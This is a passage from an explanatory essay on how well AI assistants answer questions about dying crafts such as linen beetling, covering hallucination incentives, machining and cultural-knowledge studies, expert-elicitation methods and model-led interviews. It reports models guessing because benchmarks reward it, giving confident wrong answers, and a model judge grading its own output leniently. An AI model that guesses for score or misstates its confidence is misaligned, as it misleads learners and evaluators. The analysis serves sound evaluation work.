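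The theorem also applies only to base models. The assistants people use have been trained further, partly to reduce false answers, and Kalai and colleagues point out that they need not hallucinate. A program that had a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. But it would be of little use to the learner, whose question would not be on the list.

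"Why Language Models Hallucinate" largely blames the way developers test their models for the fact that models still guess. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper covers gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will get models that guess. In a well-documented field, the guess is often right and somebody can usually correct it when it isn't, but a guess about beetling is less likely to be right and less likely to be corrected if it's wrong.

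### How accurate are assistants on craft questions?

Few studies have measured this, and most of them tested models that are now old. Their results are most useful for showing what kinds of mistakes models make, since newer models may well make fewer of them.

In *LLM-based support for digital knitting machine training*, Knisely-Medina, Balegar Mohan and Jo built a chatbot from the manuals of digital knitting machines. Fashion students who had never knitted used it while learning to operate a Kniterate machine. An expert rated the chatbot's technical accuracy at 60%. The students found it useful for terminology and basic troubleshooting, but preferred a person for anything that was visual or required judgement.

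The precision of this figure depends on how many answers the expert marked. If the expert had marked 50 answers, a score of 60% would fit a true rate from about 46% to 74%, and 500 answers would narrow the range to between 56% and 64%. The result is still sobering because machine knitting is the easy case, where the manufacturer had written the instructions down and the chatbot had access to them. Manuals mostly contain what Collins would call relational knowledge that somebody has already made the effort to describe.

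An assistant can also fail by leaving something out. In a small bricklaying trial, ChatGPT did not mention that the bricks had one face meant to show, and none of the novices thought to ask. The advice would have been incomplete even if every answer had been correct. A test that marks only the answers to set questions would miss this kind of omission.

Errors are easier to examine in machining, because plenty of skilled machinists can still check a plan. Karvonen (2025), in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, showed leading models a picture of a small brass part and asked for a detailed plan to make it on a milling machine and a lathe. Karvonen, who has machined prototype rocket-engine parts, considers this a routine job. Most of the models could not describe the part properly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the part's main features in about a quarter of its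 attempts, so Karvonen could separate visual errors from reasoning errors only in Gemini's plans.

The most instructive mistake was about keeping the part rigid. It is more than ten times as long as it is wide, so it bends or vibrates under the cutting tool. Gemini ignored this danger until Karvonen raised it, then suggested the standard remedy of supporting the free end. But the pressure of the support can bow soft brass this thin. Machinists may instead start with a much thicker bar and cut down to the final width in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal holds the part steady. Karvonen describes this as a trick that mentors teach. It contradicts the usual textbook advice to take several light cuts, so a model that has learned mainly from textbooks would tend to get it wrong.

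Gemini also commonly suggested clamping one end of the part in a block, cutting some features, and then turning the block to drill a hole. The hole belongs in the end that the block is holding, so the drill could never reach it. The test covered only one part, one person judged the plans, and the models date from early 2025. In informal retests since then, models up to Claude Fable 5 have identified more of the part's features but improved little at working out how to make it.

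In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, a mechanical engineer named Andy tried a more systematic version, giving several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, engineering drawings of two parts to make on a lathe. A program marked each plan against 30 to 50 checks that Andy had written, covering the order of operations, the choice of tools and the dimensions. The models usually put the steps in a sensible order, and all of them rejected a bar that looked long enough but would have left too little metal to grip. But on the harder part, no model produced a plan that passed every check, and some reasoned at length without giving an answer that the program could mark.

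Andy explains that a nearly perfect score isn't good enough because, if the plan leaves out a support, the part bends and every later measurement is off. Most plans that scored between 95% and 100% contained at least one mistake that would have ruined the part. Even if mistakes are independent, a model that gets each of 40 steps right 98% of the time will get the whole plan right only about 45% of the time. An evaluator of beetling advice would have the same problem, because one bad instruction on the fourth day spoils the roll however good the others were.

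### The form of the question changes the score

Results on heritage questions can depend heavily on how the evaluator asks them. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) used community sources to write 296 questions about the customs of the Igbo people of southern Nigeria. One asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces. About 30 million people speak Igbo, so the tradition is not dying, but people pass on much of the knowledge by word of mouth.

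The researchers put each question to eight models twice, once with four possible answers and once with none. They had an Igbo linguist mark the open answers to 59 of the questions. On those 59, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 97.2% with options and 26.0% without. The other six models all scored 4.5% or less without options.

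Luck explains little of the gap, since guessing among four options would give only 25%. The wrong options may have been easy to rule out. For a proverb about sharing within the extended family, one wrong option was to divide everything into strictly equal individual portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism", which someone who knew nothing about Igbo culture might well reject. The open questions were also harder, because the models had to explain the custom in two to four sentences and not merely recognise it. One linguist did all the marking, so we can't tell how much a second would have differed. Even so, the open format is much closer to what a learner at a beetling machine needs, because the learner doesn't have four options to choose from.

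For six of the eight models, asking the question in Igbo instead of English made no significant difference to cultural accuracy, which was already very low in English. Gemini was more accurate in Igbo. Most of the stronger models wrote fluently and grammatically but got the customs wrong.

The researchers also tried a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to mark the other seven models and compared its marks with the linguist's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.83 on language quality but less than 0.12 on cultural accuracy, where Gemini's marks were much higher. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to replace a missing expert with a model, because Gemini's own open answers had been fully correct only about a quarter of the time.

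*GIMMICK Globally Inclusive Multimodal Multitask Cultural Knowledge Benchmarking* (Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from an earlier test. It tested 31 models on 728 traditions from 144 countries, taken from UNESCO's list of intangible heritage, which includes traditional crafts such as a Japanese method of making silk fabric. On open questions about pictures, the best model, GPT-4o, averaged 25.44%. The models were better at naming the broad region a tradition came from than at its details, and they did worse on rituals than on food. GPT-4o is now an old model, and much of this material is on the web, so later models may have improved, but they would not improve in the same way on an unwritten craft.

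### Does confidence or repetition warn the user?

A 60% accurate assistant could still be useful if the learner could tell which answers were wrong. The learner could ask it how sure it is, and base models can be good at judging this in a limited sense. Before its further training, OpenAI's GPT-4 assigned probabilities to multiple-choice answers that closely matched how often they were right, according to results that Kalai and colleagues reprint. The match was considerably worse afterward. Users talk to the later version, and they see its wording rather than its probabilities.

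An assistant's wrong answers can sound confident. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a wrong date on all three attempts. In the Igbo test, fluent language accompanied poor knowledge, so a confident style did not indicate accuracy. Asking the assistant to check its own work may not help either. Andy let the models review their machining plans, in one version with twenty lines of hints about common mistakes, and their scores did not improve.

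Kalai and colleagues suggest changing the incentive by stating a confidence level in the question and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to match. At a level of 90%, a right answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose nine, and "I don't know" would earn nothing, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. Of the two imaginary assistants in the first section, one gave 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the more cautious one gave 57 right and 3 wrong. On a conventional test, the first scores 60 and the cautious one 57. With the penalty, the first scores −120 and the cautious one 30. Developers could use such scoring to encourage abstention, but somebody still has to mark the answers.

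Asking the same question several times looks more promising because it needs no expert. The three birthdays DeepSeek gave were all different, which should have made any user suspicious. There are 364 wrong dates, so a model that is guessing will rarely give the same one twice. If it gives the same date five times, it has probably learned that date from somewhere.

The method works less well when the errors have a common cause. Gemini's most common suggestion for clamping the brass part was impossible, so a user who asked again would often have got the same bad advice. Ramesh and colleagues also found that their privately trained models tended to repeat the same false statements. Many craft questions have only a few plausible answers, and general textbooks may recommend the wrong one.

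In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions five times each, and its most common answer is right on 60 of them. It gives the same answer all five times on 54 of those 60. If its errors vary between attempts, it might also be unanimous on 2 of the 40 it gets wrong, so 54 of its 56 unanimous answers (96%) are right. If its errors come from textbook habits, it might be unanimous on 28 of the 40, so only 54 of its 82 unanimous answers (66%) are right, hardly better than its 60% accuracy across all the questions.

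Disagreement is still a useful warning in the second case, since the assistant gets only 6 of the 18 questions with mixed answers right. The learner with the creased roll could make disagreement easier to spot by asking for a quantity, such as how many more hours to run the machine, and repeating the question in fresh conversations. If the replies range from two hours to thirty, the learner has good reason to ignore them all. Five replies of twelve hours would be harder to interpret, because they could all come from the same page about another kind of cloth.

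## How is tacit knowledge drawn out of experts, and how much is missed?

A learner who can't trust the assistant's replies needs a source that doesn't depend on published text, and the obvious one is a beetler. An evaluator writing an answer key needs a beetler too. Elicitation is any structured method for getting an expert's knowledge into a form that others can use. Recording an expert's answers to a list of questions is not enough, because even experts who want to help leave out much of what they do.

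### Why experts leave out steps

A beginner pays attention to each step of a task and can often list the steps in order. After years of practice, the steps run together without attention, and the expert can no longer observe them. An experienced driver who is asked how to change gear will probably mention the clutch and the lever, but not easing off the accelerator. The driver omits this unintentionally and may feel that the account is complete.

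Experts' accounts also leave out decisions. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), a report for the US Army, drew on interviews with experienced fire commanders, who rarely reported considering more than one option. They recognised a fire as a familiar type and thought of a usual response. A commander who realises that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor simply calls a second alarm. Even in harder cases, commanders considered options one at a time. One commander, trying to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, thought of the usual harness and saw that it would not work. The commander then rejected a second piece of standard equipment, pictured using a ladder belt and did so, without ever comparing the three.

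An interviewer who asks an expert "how do you decide?" assumes that the expert weighed alternatives. An expert who recognised the answer at once has to either say that they just knew or make up a comparison afterwards. The made-up comparison is worse for an evaluator because it looks like usable information.

Choosing whom to ask is also hard. Klein and MacGregor warn that organisations often judge expertise by rank or length of service, and that the best-qualified people may avoid interviews because they are uncomfortable talking. If a trade has only two or three practitioners left, the evaluator has to work with whoever is available.

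### Thinking aloud, and going back over a hard case

The most direct method is to have experts say whatever they are thinking while they work. The interviewer speaks only to remind them to keep talking and doesn't ask for reasons, because having to explain a step can change how a person does it. The recording preserves the order in which the expert noticed things, before anyone knew how the job would turn out. This suits slow, deliberate work such as planning how to machine a part. It reveals little about automatic steps, because the expert has no passing thought to report. Noise is also a problem, since a row of beetling machines pounding cloth would drown out most of the words.

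Klein and MacGregor could not rely on live commentary to study fires, because unusual emergencies can't be scheduled and people in the middle of one are usually unwilling to give a commentary. They describe an alternative, the critical decision method, which is an interview about a difficult incident the expert has been through. The interviewer looks for a case where someone with less experience might have failed, since any trained person can handle the routine ones. Mistakes are also useful to discuss. The researchers preferred incidents from the previous three months, though they found that people remembered critical ones well after a year or more.

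The expert first tells the whole story with as little interruption as possible. The interviewer then goes back over it to build a timeline of what happened and what the expert could see, hear or feel at each point, often with a sketch map. Next, for each moment when somebody could have acted differently, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed, what they were trying to achieve, whether it reminded them of an earlier case, what information they wished they had, and how a less experienced person might have acted.

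Suppose an interviewer asks Sam, the master beetler, about a roll of cloth he nearly ruined. The incident and his answers are invented and shouldn't be taken as facts about beetling. Sam first says only that one edge was going dry, so he took the roll off and wound it again. He gives more detail when the interviewer takes him through the timeline.

| Hour | What happened | What Sam noticed | What a newcomer might have done |
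|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | The roll was running normally | The cloth felt evenly cool | The same as Sam |
| 71 | One edge began to dry | The edge felt less cool than the middle, with no creases yet | Carried on, because the cloth looked fine |
| 72 | Sam stopped the engine and rewound the cloth | A door was open on that side | Sprayed the edge and restarted |
| 74 | The engine was running again with the door shut | Both edges felt the same | Left it until morning |

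The interviewer asks Sam why he touched the edge at hour 71 when nothing looked wrong. Sam says he always checks that side when the wind is from the east, which he had not thought worth mentioning. The interviewer then asks what he would have done if creases had already formed. Sam says that rewinding would not have helped and he would have wetted the whole roll and started again. If the creases had dried in, he would have given up on the cloth. In ten minutes, the interviewer has learned a cue Sam uses, an exception to his usual remedy and the point at which he would stop.

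Experts probably find the question about a newcomer easiest to answer. Sam may be unable to list what he knows, but he can remember what apprentices got wrong. In this story he says the beginner's mistake is spraying the edge, which the assistant in the first section recommended.

Klein and MacGregor got their best list of cues from paramedics, who described how they recognised heart attack victims, sometimes before the standard symptoms appeared. The list became the basis for a training video. In a study of tank platoon leaders, researchers compared how experts and students read the same situation, which showed what only the experts had noticed. In a 1989 paper on the method, Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor list evaluating expert systems, the advice-giving programs of the time, among its uses.

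The method has weaknesses that matter for an answer key. Klein and MacGregor admit that cues are hardest to recover when the expert recognised the situation instantly, and those may be the moments when the expert's skill mattered most. They also point out that people recall vivid events more easily than common ones, so a key built from Sam's best stories could contain four near-disasters and none of the small adjustments he makes every week. It would also rely on his memory of the open door, which nobody can check.

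Researchers can get round the last problem by staging the incident. In *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues describe a study in which 102 anaesthesiologists worked through four realistic simulated emergencies and then gave interviews about their decisions. Researchers who stage a case know what happened and can compare how several people handled it. A mill could deliberately let one edge of a spoiled roll dry, but this would tie up an engine, and with only one beetler left, there would be nobody to compare them with.

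### Sorting, mapping and joining in

Some expertise lies in telling things apart. An interviewer can draw it out with a repertory grid, a technique the psychologist George Kelly introduced in the 1950s. For example, the interviewer shows an expert three pieces of finished linen and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. If the expert says that two are "tight" and the other is "open", the interviewer turns this into a scale from 1 for tight to 5 for open, asks the expert to rate every sample on it, and then picks another three. Eight samples can form 56 different sets of three, but experts usually run out of new contrasts long before they have compared every set.

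The finished grid can reveal a distinction that the expert has not put into words. If two samples have the same rating on every scale, yet Sam would sell one and reject the other, he is using something that isn't in the grid. The interviewer can show him those two and ask again. The method needs real objects, so it works better while a mill still has good and bad cloth on hand. It also yields words like "tight", which may mean little to someone who has never held the cloth.

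In concept mapping, the expert and the interviewer write ideas in boxes and join them with labelled arrows, so that each linked pair makes a short sentence, such as "a draught dries the edge". The expert can see and fill gaps on the spot. The sentences are easy to turn into test questions, but they record what the expert believes about the process, which may be wrong, like the theory of Polanyi's cyclist.

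The interviewer can also watch the work and then try it. A beginner's mistakes prompt corrections that an expert would never think to volunteer, so this probably conveys more somatic knowledge than any interview. It is slow, since Sam needed at least a year to learn the feel of damp cloth, and the interviewer may learn the skill but still be unable to describe it. Even then, the trade would have one more person who could check an answer.

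Researchers often combine methods, which takes a lot of work. To map the thinking behind heart bypass operations, one team interviewed nine specialists and used video clips to prompt their memories. The specialists were surgeons, anaesthetists and perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine. The team identified 137 mental processes, including 33 decision points. Another group held 16 interviews with four surgeons to map one type of robotic prostate operation.

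### How much do experts leave out?

The best figures come from surgery, because surgeons teach by describing procedures and researchers can compare their descriptions with a list of steps. In one experiment, researchers recorded a small group of experts teaching a procedure and checked the transcripts against a list of 46 steps, made up of 14 points of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

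On average the experts left out 10 of the 14 points of knowledge, 14 of the 27 actions and between three and four of the five decisions. Overall they omitted about 60% of the list while trying to teach it. They explained how to carry out fewer than four of the 27 actions. An answer key based on such lessons would include many actions but rarely explain how to perform them.

The researchers then interviewed the experts using cognitive task analysis, a group of methods, including the critical decision method, for drawing out the thinking behind a difficult task. Before any prompting, the experts described an average of 20 steps, or 44% of the procedure. With structured questions they reached 31, or 66%, so about a third of the procedure was still missing.

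*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012) compared three ways of getting surgeons to explain how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube, into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons described the procedure from memory, from memory with a simulation, or in a cognitive task analysis. The cognitive task analysis produced accounts that were about 70% more complete. If the 70% is a relative gain, it is fairly close to the 55% gain in the other experiment, where the number of steps rose from 20 to 31.

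These figures probably understate the problem for a dying craft. A list of surgical steps can include only what a surgeon could describe or an observer could see, so anything the whole profession had failed to notice, like the impurity in Fogbank, would not count as an omission. Researchers could also consult other surgeons to complete the list, which is hardly possible in beetling.

With two experts, an evaluator can roughly estimate how many steps both left out, using a method biologists use to count fish. In an invented example, one beetler describes 30 steps and another describes 24, and 18 steps are on both lists. The first beetler mentioned 18 of the second's 24 steps, or 75%. If the first beetler was equally likely to mention any step, those 30 steps are about 75% of the total, which is therefore about 40. Together the two named 36 different steps, so both missed about four.

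The estimate is too low if the same steps have become automatic for both people, which is likely when they learned from the same master. If the job also includes ten steps that neither would ever think to mention, the true total is 50, but the calculation still gives 40. The Good–Turing estimate likewise missed facts that nobody writes down. A small overlap between the two accounts reliably indicates that much is missing, but a large overlap is only weak evidence that little is missing.

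Incomplete accounts can still be useful. Researchers who pooled the available studies found that people trained with material from cognitive task analysis did much better than people whose material was gathered in other ways. The effect size (Hedges's g) was 0.871, meaning that the groups' average scores differed by 0.871 times the typical spread of scores within a group. The average member of the better-trained group would have outscored about 81% of the other group. There were fairly few studies, and their results varied a good deal with the method and the setting. The studies also measured how well trainees learned, so they don't show what fraction of an expert's knowledge ended up in the material.

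### Programs built around one expert

In the 1980s many companies tried to put an expert's knowledge into a program called an expert system. It stored what people said in interviews as hundreds or thousands of rules of the form "if X, then Y". Unlike a modern assistant, the program had no general knowledge to fall back on if a rule was missing.

Campbell Soup made the best-known attempt to replace a departing expert. According to Oravec, in *Canning Knowledge*, the company had a program developed in 1985 with the help of Aldo Cimino, who was retiring after 44 years. It reportedly wanted the program to replace him and did not plan to train apprentices. Oravec writes that the program judged how long to cook the company's products, whereas the Computer History Museum's exhibition panel *Expert Systems* describes it as diagnosing faults in the cookers that sterilise food inside the cans.

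One rule on the panel covers a cooker whose temperature is wrong at a cooling spray. Under this rule, the valve is faulty if the air signals to the controller are correct but the valve is not open, and the operator should check the instruments and the air signal. Collins calls this kind of knowledge relational, and a maintenance worker could confirm it by looking at the valve. Whatever Cimino judged from the sound of a cooker would have been much harder to write as a rule.

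There is little public record of how Campbell checked the program's advice or how long it used the program. Oravec calls it an early example of a "successful" expert system, and the quotation marks are Oravec's. A later article, *Expert Systems and Knowledge-Based Engineering (1984-1991)* (Oravec, 2014), places it in a period when accusations of hype were common and treats expert systems as widely discussed examples of failure. Neither description shows whether the advice was right. If the company really trained nobody, Cimino's retirement left it with one fewer person who could tell when the program was wrong.

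The design of General Electric's system, DELTA, is better documented. It helped staff in railway repair shops find faults in diesel-electric locomotives (Bonissone and Johnson, 1983, *DELTA*). It had about 530 rules, roughly 330 for finding and repairing faults and 200 for showing users drawings, text and video. The rules partly represented the knowledge of one senior field engineer. The program prompted users for the symptoms, listed possible faults and tried to prove each one, prompting for measurements as it went. Each rule had a number between −1 and 1 for how strongly its conclusion followed, and users could answer "unknown" or ask the reason for a question.

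The company delivered the first field version, CATS-1, in July 1983 and planned six months of testing in repair shops to check the accuracy of the rules and the reliability of the hardware. It then intended to expand the system to about 1,200 rules. Bonissone and Johnson, writing during the trial, reported "promising results" but gave no figures. The outcome of the trial and the later history of the system are not well documented. Testing in repair shops was a sound plan because if a locomotive still won't pull after the repair, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, whoever supplied the rules. The planned expansion suggests that the first 530 rules covered less than half of what the developers hoped to include.

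Better evidence exists on how long such programs lasted. Gill followed up early expert systems in 1995 and found that most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned between 1987 and 1992, while about a third were still thriving. Most of the losses occurred because users didn't accept the systems, companies changed their priorities, or the developers left and nobody could maintain the rules, rather than because the systems missed their technical or economic goals. A company that had built a program to avoid depending on one expert could still lose the use of it when a programmer left.

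Some expert systems did stay in use in industry for a long time. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* examines eight of them, which Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen had helped to develop from 1986 onwards. They picked successful systems, so their cases don't show how often such projects succeed. Westinghouse put a program for predicting faults in turbines and generators into service in 1985 and later had a version for personal computers. If a turbine had broken down without warning, Westinghouse's engineers would have known that a rule was missing.

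Whether a company keeps using a program is a poor measure of the program's accuracy. A company may keep a mediocre program because it is convenient, and Gill's findings suggest that many companies dropped programs that worked. Mycin, a program for diagnosing and treating infections, is a rare case where researchers compared a system's advice with doctors' in a blind trial.

### Which answers can become test questions?

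A correct rule can do harm if people use it in the wrong situation. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that many systems relied on ready-made tactics instead of first principles, and that their rules often did not state the limits of the knowledge. A rule about an old cooker might fail on a new one, and the program would not warn the operator. An evaluator interviewing the last experts can avoid this omission by asking when each piece of advice stops being true.

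The answers make good test questions. Sam's advice to rewind a drying roll has an exception once creases have formed, so an evaluator can describe a creased roll and see whether the assistant still recommends rewinding. Exceptions are especially useful because they expose a model that only repeats the textbook answer, as Gemini did with the brass part. Stopping points test whether the assistant gives up or asks for help when it should. A question could leave out whether the creases have dried, in which case the right reply is to ask.

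Cues work as test questions if the expert can describe them in terms that other people understand. For example, someone who has never seen a beetling engine could ask the assistant, "Which part of the roll would you check first, and what would you feel for?" and mark its answer against Sam's. Beginners' mistakes can also serve as wrong options in a multiple-choice question or as a list of things the assistant should not recommend.

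Sensations and movements are much less suitable for written tests. Sam can say that a dry edge feels less cool, but a written test can't establish how much less cool it must feel before it is too dry. The evaluator might use a photograph or a moisture reading instead, if it captures what his hand detects. Whether language models can infer such knowledge from what experts do is a separate question.

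The expert's explanations belong in the notes but not in the key, unless somebody has tested them. Sam may be right to check the roll when the wind is in the east and wrong about why it matters. The same applies to his claims about what would have happened. In the invented incident, he saw that the cloth came out well after he rewound it, but he only believes that spraying would have spoiled it, since nobody sprayed that roll. A key that marks spraying as wrong could penalise an assistant that has found a cheaper remedy. If Sam once watched an apprentice spray an edge and ruin the cloth, the interviewer should record that roll too, including how dry it was at the time.

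## Can a language model find what experts cannot say?

Sam might never think to mention that he checks one edge of the roll when the wind is from the east, but someone who watched him long enough could notice. A language model might find habits like this in records of what experts do, without relying on their explanations. Cho, Funk, Gupta and Yang tried this with maths tutors in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They had a model infer how expert tutors respond to a pupil's mistake, then compared its account with one from experts themselves.

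### Steps inferred from tutors' replies

The data were 700 short exchanges between tutors and pupils in grades one to five, collected by another team. Each ends with a pupil's mistake and has two replies, one from the original novice tutor and one that an expert wrote later. In one exchange, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the pupil says that ten are left. The novice called it a good try and awarded a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the ones Mike ate.

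The earlier team had also used cognitive task analysis to interview four expert tutors, and turned their answers into a three-step guide. In this guide, the tutor works out the type of error, picks a strategy from a list and identifies its purpose.

Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o write rival guides from three prompts. The first asked only for the thinking process of expert maths teachers, so the model could draw only on its training. The second added 320 of the exchanges, with both replies to each mistake. The third added the exchanges and required exactly three steps, to match the experts' guide. GPT-4o's training data ended 16 days before the earlier team first released its paper, so the model could not have copied the experts' guide from that paper.

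In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to answer 122 mistakes that had not been used to write it. The second was a trial whose plan the researchers registered in advance. People who had never tutored maths studied one of the guides and three worked examples, then each replied to five mistakes. The researchers recruited 100 people per group and excluded those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check.

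GPT-4o also rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring and, in the first experiment, for how human they sounded. To count as useful, a reply had to help the pupil find the mistake rather than just give the answer.

| Guide | GPT-4o's gain over having no guide | Novices in the trial | Novices' shortfall against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 0.84 |
| Experts' own three steps | 0.47 | 87 | 0.43 |
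| GPT-4o, no exchanges | 0.43 | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, 320 exchanges | 0.72 | 91 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o, 320 exchanges, three steps | 0.62 | 94 | 0.46 |

The guide that GPT-4o wrote freely from the exchanges beat the experts' own guide by 0.25 points in the first experiment and 0.52 in the second. Both differences were statistically significant. Novices who used GPT-4o's guide scored about the same as experts, but the margin of error was wide, from 0.6 points worse to 0.8 points better.

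### What the model picked up

Much of the advantage was in tone. Novices with the exchange-based guide scored 0.82 points higher for caring than those with the experts' guide. The difference in usefulness was not significant, and must have been about 0.2 points, since the overall advantage of 0.52 is an average across the two ratings.

The second of the guide's eight steps was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and the last was to end with praise. About 60% of the replies written with this guide opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% of those written with the guide that GPT-4o wrote without being given any exchanges. The experts' guide mentioned encouragement only as an option in long lists. But expert tutors could surely have told an interviewer that children need encouragement, so this is weak evidence that the model found something they could not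 say.

The two guides also differed in form, since the experts' was a scheme for classifying decisions and GPT-4o's was a set of instructions with explanations. When GPT-4o had the same exchanges but had to keep to three steps, novices did no better than with the experts' guide. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the earlier team wrote up its interviews.

Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers replaced the exchange-based guide with general tutoring tips from two university sources. GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with the tips as with the guide. But the replies based on the guide scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher on usefulness, which suggests that the model had learned something specific to teaching maths. This difference didn't show in the overall score because the replies based on the general tips scored so well on caring.

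In a repeat of the first experiment with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the models' guides also beat the experts' guide, but those written from the exchanges were not significantly better than those written without them. The models' training data may already have covered how good tutors respond, and may have included the earlier team's paper, since the data run into 2025. Published text would help less with a beetling guide, so the guide would depend much more on the records.

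To check GPT-4o's ratings, the researchers had eight people with an average of 35 months' maths tutoring experience rate 40 of the replies. GPT-4o's ratings matched theirs at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. The tutors' combined usefulness ratings were reliable, so the weaker match probably isn't because usefulness is a vague idea.

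The differences between the groups also imply that GPT-4o rated the experts' real replies only about 0.04 points above its own replies written without a guide, which is another reason for caution. Either GPT-4o already tutored about as well as the experts, or its ratings did not capture whatever the experts did better. Measuring how much pupils learned would have helped settle this, but no pupil received the new replies.

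### What would replace the exchanges in a craft?

Tutors work largely in words, so their behaviour was already in a form a language model could use. Smyth works alone and has no reason to describe his work. A camera could film his hands and a meter could record how damp the cloth is, but somebody would have to choose what to record. If a log included the wind direction and every time Sam touched an edge, a model might connect the two. Without the wind direction, it would have only a list of touches at irregular times. At Fogbank, nobody tracked the effect of the impurity, so a model given the production logs might have had nothing to find.

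The number of examples matters too. In the tutoring study, guides based on one to three exchanges gave unstable results at or below the experts' level, and quality levelled off once the model had enough examples. Collecting 320 rolls of linen, at 140 hours each on one engine running ten hours a day, would take about 18 years. But each roll involves many decisions, so if an observer recorded 20 per roll, 16 rolls would supply 320 decisions in under a year. These decisions would be less informative than 320 separate exchanges, because those about the same roll share the same cloth and much of the same weather.

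The tutoring data also showed how a novice and an expert each responded to the same mistake. Two beetlers can't both treat the same drying edge, but before Sam acts, a newcomer standing beside him could write down what they would do. This would take little effort and would show where his judgement differs from common sense.

Even with good records, the result would be hard to evaluate, because hardly anyone could rate advice about a creased roll the way the eight tutors rated replies to children.

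### Can a model conduct the interview?

A model, rather than a person, could interview experts while they are still available. In most studies of model-led interviews, students, consumers or office staff discussed things they could readily put into words, so the results provide little evidence about tacit knowledge.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview about seeking academic help, led either by a small language model or by one of two trained but non-expert interviewers. Both kinds of interview took about the same time. The model asked an average of 31 questions, compared with 14 for the human interviewers, and collected 65% more text. Answers to the human interviewers were somewhat more specific, scoring 3.8 compared with 3.6 on a five-point scale. That difference could easily be due to chance, but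 the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the model skipped questions, while none of the 21 interviewed by people did.

Asking more questions can help an interviewer cover more topics. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026), AI interviewers covered more themes than human interviewers in three of the four parts of the interview, including 7.29 themes against 6.08 in the part on how people came to buy a product. Human interviewers got more depth in a short part on how people used the product and felt about it. With Sam, the useful detail came from asking why he touched an edge that looked fine, and thirty other questions might not have revealed it.

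Model-written questions can also omit what matters in a particular field. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) found them broadly comparable to human-written ones, but a generic question about potential partners left out a crucial consideration that an expert would have included.

*LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) measured how much a chatbot missed in interviews by comparing what it found with a list of what it should have found. Students read a description of a ski resort or a hair salon and played its owner, while the chatbot, built on GPT-4o, tried to find out what software the business needed. The better version fully recovered 61% of the requirements and partly recovered another 13%. It missed the rest, about a quarter, although the students had just read them. There was no comparable figure for human interviewers, but reviewers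 found that the chatbot made roughly as many interviewing mistakes as trained students had in an earlier study.

In one exchange, the chatbot asked a participant to describe how a customer would make a booking. The participant wasn't sure and asked for help, so the chatbot supplied the steps itself. If Sam hesitated and then agreed to a suggestion like that, the model's guess would enter the answer key as his knowledge.

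The write-up can introduce errors too. Roudiere and Lento, in *From Tacit Knowledge to Structured Documents*, had a model interview 12 consultants and draft reports on their projects. Sessions averaged 94 minutes, whereas consultants had needed four to five hours to write a report by hand. Users found the questions relevant but sometimes repetitive, and they still had to proofread because the model occasionally invented content. Roudiere and Lento also describe a 2025 study by Kuks and colleagues in which experts rated a chatbot's interviews well, but the summaries had gaps and some hallucinations.

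*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) advises researchers not to treat a model's output as a verbatim transcript, so an evaluator should keep a recording. A recording of speech still omits whatever an expert would rather show than say. The interviewer in *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) was developed with the founder of the interview method it follows, but it accepts only words. If Sam held up a piece of cloth and said "like this", a text-only interviewer would receive only those two words.

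### When a model writes the answer key

Suppose a model interviews Sam, fills the gaps in his account with textbook advice and turns the result into 100 questions with an answer key. In this invented example, 12 answers in the key are wrong because the textbook advice doesn't suit beetled linen. One assistant gives the same textbook advice on those 12 questions and is right on 70 of the other 88, so it scores 82 with only 70 correct answers. A better assistant is right on all 12 and on 74 of the others, but it scores only 74 because its 12 correct answers don't match the key. The worse assistant therefore ranks higher, and the scores alone don't reveal the error.

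Published studies already contain parts of this loop. Roudiere and Lento used the same model, Gemma 3 27B, to write the consultants' reports and to grade them. It gave its own reports an average of 6.84 out of 10, compared with 6.47 for the best handwritten group. Its grades rose with the quality labels a senior employee had given 191 earlier reports, so they carried some information. But the grades covered qualities such as grammar, clarity and completeness, so a fluent false statement would not necessarily have lost marks.

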